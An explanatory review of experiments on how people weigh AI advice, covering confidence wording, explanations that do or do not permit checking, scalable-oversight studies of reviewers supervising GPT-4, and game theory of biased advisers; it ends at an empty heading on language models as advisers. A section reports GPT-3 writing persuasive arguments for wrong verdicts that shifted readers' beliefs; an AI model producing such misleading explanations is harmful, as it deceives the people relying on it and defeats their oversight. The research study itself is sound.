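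Participants' confidence in their final decisions moved even closer to the system's. When the system was an adviser, their average confidence differed from the system's by 7.9 points for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final ones. It is reasonable to be surer after a reliable system agrees with you. But if head office asks the officer how sure she is, her "about 80%" may be largely the system's figure, so head office should not count it as a second opinion.

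### Confidence in words

Usually a system gives no confidence label or percentage, and users have to judge its confidence from the way it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' impressions with the probability a model assigns internally to its answer. They recorded that probability for each question and had the model explain its answer, then showed people the question and explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across the experiments, 301 people judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o.

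Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and could hardly tell good answers from bad ones. Their discrimination score was about 0.59 or 0.60 for each of the three models, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The internal probabilities contained some information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached readers.

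In a second experiment the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probability. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. Readers also trusted long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The additional text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance.

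Researchers have studied hedging phrases in their own right, including in "I'm not sure, but..." (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of reliance and trust. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia task with invented answers to measure how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. People relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and those introduced with "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Some near-synonyms had very different effects, with 52% reliance for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

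If readers respond to hedges this strongly, a developer could help them by making a model's wording follow its internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting only the ratings from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the probability. In those ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, than with the models' default explanations. But no participant spent a session with a model whose wording consistently followed its internal probability.

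Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves after reading the model's explanation. Matched wording improved their judgments but not the accuracy of their answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. They had rejected some of the model's weaker answers but did not know better ones. The same hedge would be useful to the purchasing officer, who could forward a doubtful answer to a lawyer.

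### Too little weight

The main worry in these experiments is that people will believe a system because it is confident. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, first released as a working paper in 2023, radiologists mostly made the opposite mistake and trusted the system too little. They did so even though the researchers had shown them beforehand how well the system performed on various conditions and how it compared with radiologists.

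The experiment also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses on average, unlike seeing the predictions. Some radiologists assessed the same patients again after at least two weeks, so that the researchers could see how a prediction changed the same doctor's view of the same case.

To describe how the radiologists combined the two sources, Agarwal and colleagues use a formula for the odds a person ends up with:

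log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the system's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

A person who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the system too little weight compared with her own judgment, which the paper calls automation neglect. In the officer's case, her own reading gave odds of 1.5 to 1 against and the system gave 4 to 1 in favour. If her b were 0.5 and her d were 1, the system's 4 would count only as its square root, 2. Her combined odds would be 2 to 1.5, or 57% for yes, when the right figure is 73%.

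The AI system's predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses when the system was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

This kind of harm can come from the radiologists' other mistake, treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, but not from automation neglect alone. Suppose a radiologist examines a faint shadow and correctly dismisses it, and the system gives a probability of 50% because of the same shadow. The prediction should hardly change her estimate, because she has already taken the shadow into account. But if she treats the prediction as new evidence, she will raise her estimate. So she can give too little weight to the system's predictions in general but too much to this one.

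Self-confidence also makes people less willing to take advice. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI prediction and a statement that the system was either 51% or 80% accurate. The table shows how often they changed their prediction when the AI disagreed.

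| Participant's confidence in her own prediction | "51% accurate" | "80% accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 45% |

If a system really is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of yours, you should switch whenever it disagrees with you, unless you are right more than 80% of the time yourself. Even the unsure participants switched less than half the time. They may not have believed the 80% figure, which would be sensible because short-term share prices are hard to predict and the researchers had assigned the two percentages at random. The stated accuracy made a clear difference only to confident participants. For the unsure ones, the difference between 40% and 45% could be chance.

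### When people do one and when the other

The same people can trust an AI system too much and too little in a single session, so these experiments don't really conflict over which mistake people make. In the logic-puzzle experiment, participants accepted wrong answers when the system stated high confidence and rejected right answers when it stated low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues treat both as biases, but the second looks like the clearer mistake given the system's record. The system was right on half the puzzles, and its high and low confidence labels matched whether its answers were right in only 8 of 15 cases. Even its low-confidence answers were probably more likely to be right than those of a participant working alone, who would get about a quarter right.

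What people are told about a system affects which mistakes they make. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group worked alone. The other four groups saw predictions from a system that was right 80% of the time, with different information about its reliability. One of these groups saw the output of what the researchers call a self-assessing model. The researchers had trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes and used it to categorize the people whose incomes were being predicted. With each prediction, participants in this group saw how accurate the system had been for similar people, for instance 82.5%.

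The system was wrong on eight of the 40 scored cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the confidence or accuracy figure was misleadingly high in four and appropriately low in the other four. The table gives each group's score and its members' odds of following the system, as a multiple of the odds in the group that saw only predictions.

| Information given | Score | Odds: system right | Odds: system wrong, high figure | Odds: system wrong, low figure |
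|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 (could be chance) | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Confidence in each prediction | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The statement about overall accuracy seems to have made people more willing to follow the system, whether it was right or wrong. It could therefore correct a general reluctance to use the system, but only the confidence figures for individual predictions gave people a reason to follow one prediction and reject another. People who saw these figures followed right advice more often and wrong advice with a low figure less often, but they were fooled more often when the figure was misleading. On balance the figures helped, since the group that saw them scored slightly above the 80% that copying the system every time would have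 scored.

Guo, Wu and colleagues distinguish the loss from siding with a system too often or too rarely from the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the system is overall can reduce only the first kind of loss. Showing its confidence in each answer can also reduce the second, if that confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Behzad and colleagues think that the self-assessing model helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than the confidence score did, because it misled them less often. But the difference was within the margin of error, and the group that saw the confidence score had the higher average. Participants also did not rate the self-assessing system as better at knowing its own limitations. In practice, how well a figure discriminates may matter more than where it comes from.

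Participants in that study learned after every decision whether they had been right, and misleading figures still fooled them. They may have learned from the feedback that high figures usually accompany right answers, which was true here, but they couldn't have learned in advance which high figure would be wrong. Relying on a generally useful signal will sometimes lead to mistakes. In the study by Li and colleagues, feedback instead gave people evidence about their own accuracy and reduced the influence of the system's confidence. A reviewer who never learns how her decisions turned out gets no such evidence about either the system's figures or her own accuracy.

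The person's own knowledge matters too. The control group in the income study scored 78% without help, nearly as well as the system, so participants had useful knowledge of their own when a low figure made them doubt a prediction. The task also had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right one. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, multiple-choice participants who rejected an answer had three other options and little idea which to pick. These differences probably explain much of why a useful signal of confidence improved decisions in one study and not in the other, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

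It may also matter whether people see the advice before or after they answer. The puzzle-solvers and the share-price forecasters committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The multiple-choice participants saw the model's answer first and usually went along with it. An officer who reads the system's "yes" before she opens the contract is more like the multiple-choice participants.

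Most of these people used a system for an hour or less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and rates of agreement can't distinguish between the two. Patient mortality did not change, but it might not reflect a modest rise in missed or mistaken diagnoses.

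If people discount a system's confidence, a developer might be tempted to exaggerate it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that making a system seem more confident than it was could improve people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues object that in high-stakes work this would lead people to follow confident errors. The right amount of exaggeration would also depend on the user. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. A confidence figure inflated enough to persuade the first group would give the second group even less reason to check the findings.

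## Explanations the reviewer cannot check

A stated confidence of 90% gives the purchasing officer nothing to examine, but if the system's answer is wrong, she may be able to spot the flaw in its remark about clause 14. However, a system can also write a plausible argument for a wrong answer, which makes the error harder to catch. The explanations in the experiments below all came from AI systems, some of them simulated.

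### The case for verification

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the answer. They count a decision as improved only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Showing that the person does better with the system than without it would prove little, because when a system is much more accurate than its user, anything that makes her trust it more will raise her score, even an explanation she has not understood. She would do better still by copying every answer.

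To be more accurate than either she or the system would be alone, the reviewer has to follow the system when it is right and overrule it at least some of the time when it is wrong. She therefore needs a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The system's stated confidence already helps to some extent if it tends to be higher for right answers, so an explanation is useful only if it helps her tell them apart better than the confidence alone does.

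Most explanations don't help a reviewer check whether a system's answer is right, according to Fok and Weld, because they describe how the system reached it, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Suppose a system labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what drove the label, but the label is still wrong. Reviewers take highlights that seem sensible as confirmation, and often explain away ones that seem odd. Even a reviewer who spots a bad reason has to work out the answer from scratch, because it may still be right.

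Highlighting can also settle a question when the highlighted text is enough to establish the answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born, the reader needs only a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm. For many tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no text would be enough.

On this view, whether an explanation is faithful to what went on inside the system hardly matters for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the justification afterwards, and the justification can still be sound. If clause 14 determines the correct decision, the officer does not need to know whether it was the system's real reason.

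Confirming the explanation may not settle whether the recommendation is right, though. Fok and Weld imagine a system that has to identify which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route, and that draws the route to the exit it recommends. The user can see that this route is open but not that the others are longer. They predict that this drawing would not help the user, but that drawing the shortest route to each of the three exits would. Similarly, even if a lawyer confirms for the officer that clause 14 overrides clause 6, something in the forty attachments might restore the notice period.

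When a person can check the answers, even a bad system can be useful. Fok and Weld give the example of someone who classifies 80% of images correctly on her own and has help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the system is right, she can use those answers and classify the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). Similarly, Laughlin and Ellis found in 1986 that a group working on mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the others.

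The evidence for the argument is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five people and systems working together did better than either alone. In the other 24 the explanation did not allow verification. People and systems together failed to outperform the better of the two in 21 of these, and in the remaining three they outperformed it but did just as well without the explanations.

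The argument seems stronger than the table, where the split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already published. Since verifiability is a matter of degree, they could have put a doubtful case in either column.

### What checking costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) is one of the five successes. It answers an older claim that explanations never stop people from accepting wrong answers. The researchers thought that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had no reason to check it.

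The test used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the route highlighted, and it went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50). It made no detectable difference in the smallest (10 by 10), which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had also expected a reduction in the middle-sized mazes but did not find one. They suggest that those mazes were still not hard enough. This may be true, but the theory did not include a threshold, set in advance, for how hard a maze must be for the route to help.

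In another experiment, the system gave the route in words ("left, up, right"). The words contained the same information as the highlighting, but participants had to trace the route through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with highlighting and no different from when the system gave no explanation. Most explanations from language models are prose, so the written routes are probably closer to the officer's situation than the highlighted ones.

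People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. So a reviewer who is able to check a suggestion may still skip the check if it isn't worth the effort to her.

All this supports Fok and Weld and adds a condition. Even when an explanation makes checking possible, checking must also be much easier than doing the task, and the reviewer must care enough to check.

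The mazes were unusually easy to check in one respect, because every wrong answer contained a visible mistake. In a small follow-up with 15 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system that could mark its own mistake could presumably have avoided making it, and a language model that misreads a contract cannot mark where it went wrong.

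### Arguments for the wrong answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines explanations that contain no such giveaway. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for each of a set of true and false news headlines. They call an explanation deceptive if it argues for the wrong verdict. The term does not imply that the model intended to deceive, since it only completed the sentences it was given.

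The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from the AI system and could then change their ratings. The feedback was only a verdict for some people and a verdict with an explanation for others. Each person received both right and wrong verdicts.

Danry and colleagues found that a wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, they report that belief fell by 1.72 points and then by a further 0.72. But in a regression like theirs, such figures can be differences from the effect on false headlines, in which case belief in true headlines would have fallen by about 1.0 and then by a further 0.4. Either way, the explanations made wrong verdicts more convincing.

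The paper is better known for finding that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler reason may be the limits of the rating scale. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If participants' initial ratings mostly leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations would move them more even if the two kinds were equally persuasive.

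An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports the same result for 1,192 participants, but it should not count as a second experiment.

The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity, counting an explanation as valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones, about as much as a deceptive explanation added on average. For true headlines there was no clear difference. Some readers therefore seem to have noticed when an explanation did not support its verdict, at least for false headlines.

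This fits the argument about verification, because a reader can check an explanation's logic without knowing the subject. She can't check the premises that way, so a valid argument from a false premise will pass. Danry and colleagues describe a chatbot that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production and names two processes, lyophilisation and chromatography, as the source of the emissions. Vaccine manufacturers do use both, so a reader who looked them up would find part of the explanation confirmed, but there is no evidence that either produces significant emissions.

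People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. This is surprising because knowing a subject ought to help people check an explanation's premises. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the cause. But people rated their knowledge after seeing the AI system's feedback, so a fluent explanation may instead have made them feel better informed. The result is not evidence that real expertise makes people easier to fool.

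People's scores on a test of resisting tempting but wrong first answers did not predict whether they would resist the explanations. People who trusted the AI system more were more easily swayed by a wrong verdict alone, but the extra effect of an explanation was no larger for them than for others. Warning people not to trust AI systems might therefore do little to reduce the persuasive effect of the explanation itself.

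GPT-3 is several generations old, and the researchers used only its best explanations. The size of the effect may well differ for current systems.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A reviewer who cannot judge an explanation still has to decide what to do with the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked at what people do in experiments on "scalable oversight", the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a well-known 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while talking to a language model. Participants did better than both the model alone and people without it, and many readers took this as a sign that people can get good answers from a model they cannot fully trust.

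Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts from a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and those who sent none did best. If participants had been catching errors by questioning the model, one might expect those who sent more messages to do better. The researchers suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

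Suppose a reviewer faces 100 questions with four options each. She knows the answers to 40 and can only guess at the other 60, so alone she gets 40 + 15 = 55 right on average. A weak model is right on 60% of the questions she knows and 60% of those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the rest, she gets 40 + 36 = 76. A strong model is right on 95 questions, including all 40 that she knows.

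| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 55 | 55 |
| Model alone | 60 | 95 |
| Reviewer and model together | 76 | 95 |
| Model's errors that she corrects | 16 of 40 | 0 of 5 |

The reviewer and the weak model together do much better than either alone, although she assesses none of the arguments. She corrects 16 of the model's errors because she already knows those answers, and accepts the other 24. She corrects none of the strong model's errors, because they are all on questions she can't answer.

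In general, her contribution is k × (1 − a), where k is the share of questions she knows and a is the model's accuracy on those questions. As a approaches 1, her contribution approaches 0, however many questions she knows. If she is also wrong about two of the 40 answers she thinks she knows, the pair scores 93, which is lower than the model would score alone.

This complicates the test used by Fok and Weld, who take a pair scoring higher than either party alone as the sign that an explanation has worked. A pair can reach such a score without verifying anything. Fok and Weld's table counts the study by Bowman and colleagues among the five successes, but apparently for a different task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they did not have time to read. On that task, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy, and a reviewer who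 had not read the story could rarely have answered alone.

The evidence from the exam questions is only suggestive. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if people questioned the model sensibly. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gains.

The strategy also requires people to know the limits of their own judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful, a task at which people are generally no better than chance. They saw predictions, without explanations, from a fictitious lie detector with an accuracy of either 54% or 89%. They followed the more accurate detector more closely, but they departed further from more confident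 predictions, especially predictions that someone was lying. Their changes either made the detector's judgements worse or did not improve them.

This was partly because participants overrated their ability to spot lies. They may also have been reluctant to accuse anyone. Some of the pattern may arise simply because a person who ignores the system and stays near the middle of the scale will be further from a confident prediction than from a hesitant one. Still, the confident share-price forecasters were also the least willing to defer.

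### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. Another group also read the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

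For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers and gave them far more time. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each of the two options. They then read a long answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without help from AI, they gave their final probabilities. The intervention group, half of the freelancers, also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

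GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The control group scored 74% and the intervention group 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each participant spent roughly 16 hours on research, and the average participant would have scored slightly higher by copying the model's answers.

The participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they had done their research. This happened in both groups, for wrong answers as well as right ones. The increase was smaller when the answer was wrong, so the participants' research or judgement helped them somewhat to tell wrong answers from right ones.

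Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction justifies only slightly more confidence. If research turns up a contradiction for one wrong answer in five and never for a right one, a reviewer who starts at 75% confidence and finds nothing should move to about 79%. If she finds a contradiction, she should drop to zero. Her average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 63%, but in the experiment average confidence in wrong answers rose.

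Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who expected the model to be right may have counted every fact that matched part of its answer as support for the whole answer. The vaccine example shows this danger, since its supporting details are real but its conclusion is false. Some of the rise could also have come from participants having more time to take in the model's argument. A group that gave a second set of probabilities without doing research would have helped to separate these two explanations.

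People who received GPT-4's checking questions gained as much confidence in its wrong answers as the control group did, and less in its right ones. For every wrong answer, an expert in the subject thought that at least one of the six questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. On average, only 39% of the questions met that standard, or 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. One participant described researching each question to see whether the results agreed with the AI system's answer. They did, even though the answer was wrong.

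The participants were not specialists, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. A lawyer could have checked the contract questions much more easily and would probably have caught more of the errors. With a newer model, though, a lawyer could spot fewer of the remaining errors at a glance.

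## Advice from a party with its own interest

As far as anyone knows, GPT-4's wrong answers to the freelancers were honest mistakes. But an adviser may know the right answer and benefit if the receiver acts on a different one. Economists have a precise model of how much such an adviser can credibly say. People have played it as a game in laboratories for about thirty years, and in 2026 researchers tried it with language models as the advisers.

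### How much a biased adviser can say

Suppose the purchasing officer has to buy software licences. The hospital needs between 0 and 1,000, and as far as she knows, every number in that range is equally likely. A consultant has surveyed the staff and knows the exact number. He earns a commission, so he wants her to buy 100 more than the hospital needs, but no more than that, because he would lose the account if the surplus were obvious. He can tell her anything, and she can't check it.

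Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of advice in a general form, and much of the later work uses one simple case. The hidden fact, called the state and written ω, can be any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The sender sees it and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

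so the receiver wants a to equal ω, and the sender wants it to equal ω + b. On this scale the consultant's b is 0.1. The officer knows b but not ω.

She cannot take any exact number from him at face value. If she believed whatever he said, he would add 100. If she subtracted 100 to correct for that, he would add 200. However much she subtracts, he does best by adding 100 more than that.

He can still tell her something if he is vague. Crawford and Sobel show that in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by abandoning) the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the state lies in. Suppose there are two ranges, with a boundary at t. If the officer hears "below t", her best choice is the middle of that range, t/2. If she hears "above t", it is (1 + t)/2. A consultant who sees a state of exactly t must be indifferent between the two statements. If he preferred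 "above", so would a consultant who saw a slightly lower number, and the boundary would not hold. The action he wants, t + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two actions he can bring about:

t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. So she buys 150 if the consultant says "fewer than 300" and 650 if he says "more than 300". If the true number is exactly 300, he would like her to buy 400, which is 250 away from both 150 and 650.

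Suppose the hospital needs 200 licences and he wants her to buy 300. If he tells the truth, she buys 150, which is 150 too few for him. If he lies, she buys 650, which is 350 too many, so he does better by telling the truth. Exact numbers wouldn't keep him honest, because he would always gain by exaggerating a little. With only two statements available, he can't exaggerate a little, and the lie here would make her buy far more than he wants.

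The officer's average squared error is the sum of each range's width cubed, divided by 12. That gives (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing. Her typical error falls from 289 licences to 176.

The sender could not credibly use three ranges. By the same reasoning about boundaries, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b (0.4 here), so three ranges would take up more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. Even a tiny conflict of interest removes a lot of detail. At b = 0.01, the sender can use at most seven ranges. The lowest is 0.023 wide and the highest 0.263, so he can be most exact when the news goes against his interest.

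As b grows, the boundary ½ − 2b falls, reaching zero at b = 0.25. If a consultant with that bias finds that the hospital needs no licences, he would like her to buy 250, which is equally far from 0 and from the 500 she would buy if she had heard nothing. With any larger bias, he would prefer 500 to 0 even when the hospital needs none, so he would never willingly say anything that lowered her order, and she should ignore him.

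These ranges are the most the sender can credibly convey. There is also always what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender says anything and the receiver ignores it.

The consultant's lack of credibility hurts him. His average loss is 0.041 in the two-range equilibrium, and it would be 0.01 if he could bind himself to tell the officer the exact number. The officer could also do better by buying whatever number he named. She would buy 100 licences too many every time, but her average squared error would fall from 0.031 to 0.01. This amounts to letting him decide, which stops being a good idea when the bias is large.

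### What people do

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a simplified sender-receiver game for money. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a number. The sender could also be vague by having the computer choose the number to send at random from a set such as "5 or 7 or 9". The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by choosing the number drawn, and the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher than that number by a gap d. Both players knew the payoffs, no two people played each other twice, and both learned the outcome after each round.

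Theory predicts that the sender will be completely honest when d is 0.5. When d is 1.2, it predicts that he will reveal only whether the state is low (1 or 3) or high (5, 7 or 9). When d is 2, he will reveal only whether the state is 1, and when d is 4, he will reveal nothing. The table gives the predicted correlations, followed by the actual ones.

| Gap d | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
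|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As theory predicts, every correlation falls as interests diverge. But at all gaps above 0.5, senders revealed more and receivers relied on their messages more than theory predicts, which economists call overcommunication. When d was 4, for example, the message "5" should have carried no information, but the state behind it was 1 in 44% of cases and 7 or 9 in only 11%, with an average of 3.25.

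Much of this extra information did not affect the decision. If all receivers had subtracted the same amount from every message, the last column would match the first, and its value at a gap of 2 would be 0.73 rather than 0.62. Receivers evidently interpreted the same number differently, with some believing it and others subtracting the full gap.

At a gap of 4, this left the receivers with 65.8 points on average, when they could have expected 71.6 by choosing 5 every time without reading the message. The senders gained, earning 36.9 points against a predicted 29.5. The messages did contain useful information, and a receiver could have beaten 71.6 by discounting them correctly, so the receivers' mistake was using the messages wrongly rather than too little.

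In a session of 31 rounds at the largest gap, Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning, even though everyone saw after each round whether the sender had exaggerated. In other sessions, the sender had only a noisy hint of the state. Receivers trusted the messages just as much, so they probably weren't simply deferring to someone who knew the answer.

### Dislike of lying, or not thinking far enough ahead

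People may overcommunicate because lying has a cost for them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a cost that grows with the size of the lie. In a simple version, a sender who states m when the truth is ω loses k(m − ω)² from his ordinary payoff. If the receiver subtracts c from every number, the sender's best exaggeration is (b + c)/(1 + k). The receiver subtracts exactly what the sender adds when both amounts are b/k. With k = 1, the consultant adds 100 and the officer subtracts 100. A bigger lie would cost the consultant more than it gained him, so he adds no more, and the officer learns the exact number. (This assumes that the consultant can name numbers above 1,000.) As k approaches zero, the exaggeration grows without limit and the problem approaches Crawford and Sobel's.

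Alternatively, people may reason only a step or two ahead. In Cai and Wang's account, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. A slightly shrewder sender expects to be believed, so he states the number he wants the receiver to choose, which is the state plus d. A receiver who expects this subtracts d, a sender who expects the subtraction adds 2d, and so on. If this reasoning continued indefinitely, the messages would carry no information, but most people stop early. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of participants to one of these types, and a mixture of the types with some random noise reproduced the average results well.

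That fit can't show whether a sender who tells the truth is "simple" or a sophisticated person who dislikes lying. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong, designed to tell the two apart. In the main game, the sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could send "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z. Each cell gives the sender's points and then the receiver's.

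| Receiver's choice | If the colour is blue | If the colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 and 80 | 30 and 10 |
| Y | 10 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Z | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

In equilibrium, the messages carry no information and the receiver always chooses Z, earning 50. In the experiment, receivers earned 57.6 on average, so some information got through.

To find out why, Lafky and colleagues had 160 of the students play in teams of two. Before choosing, each teammate wrote down what they expected the other side to do, what their own team should do, and why. The computer then carried out one teammate's choice, which gave both a reason to explain themselves properly. The students also did a task with nobody to mislead. They rolled two dice on a computer and were asked to report the lower number, earning more for a higher report.

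Senders' honesty about the dice only weakly predicted their honesty about the colour, so a dislike of lying seems to explain only part of their truthfulness about the colour. Telling senders whether the current round would count towards the receivers' pay made no difference, so concern for the receivers' earnings seems to have played little part. The great majority of truthful messages about the colour were the most profitable choice for the sender, given what the sender expected the receiver to do.

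A sender can gain the most from a message that is true but unhelpful. Suppose he sees green and expects the receiver to take messages literally. "Green" leads to Y and earns him 10 points, "Blue" leads to X and earns him 30, and "Either" leads to Z and earns him 50. Senders who saw green chose "Either" 53% of the time and "Blue" 43%. Since those who saw blue almost always said so, 92% of "Either" messages came from senders who had seen green. A receiver who understood this and chose Y would have averaged about 74 points, but the most common response to "Either" was Z, which earned 50.

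Calculation is enough to explain most of the truthful messages in the experiment, but a dislike of lying may also have played a part, since a sender who hated lying would also have chosen "Either" over "Blue". Gneezy (2005) found that people were less willing to take a profitable action if it involved a lie, even when everyone's payoffs were the same with or without the lie. Other results favour limited reasoning. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, but the departure from equilibrium was smaller when the game had three states instead of five. A dislike of lying shouldn't depend on the number of states. Sutter (2009) reported that many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. A record of true statements may therefore be a poor guide to how a person will behave when lying is profitable.

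### Language models as advisers

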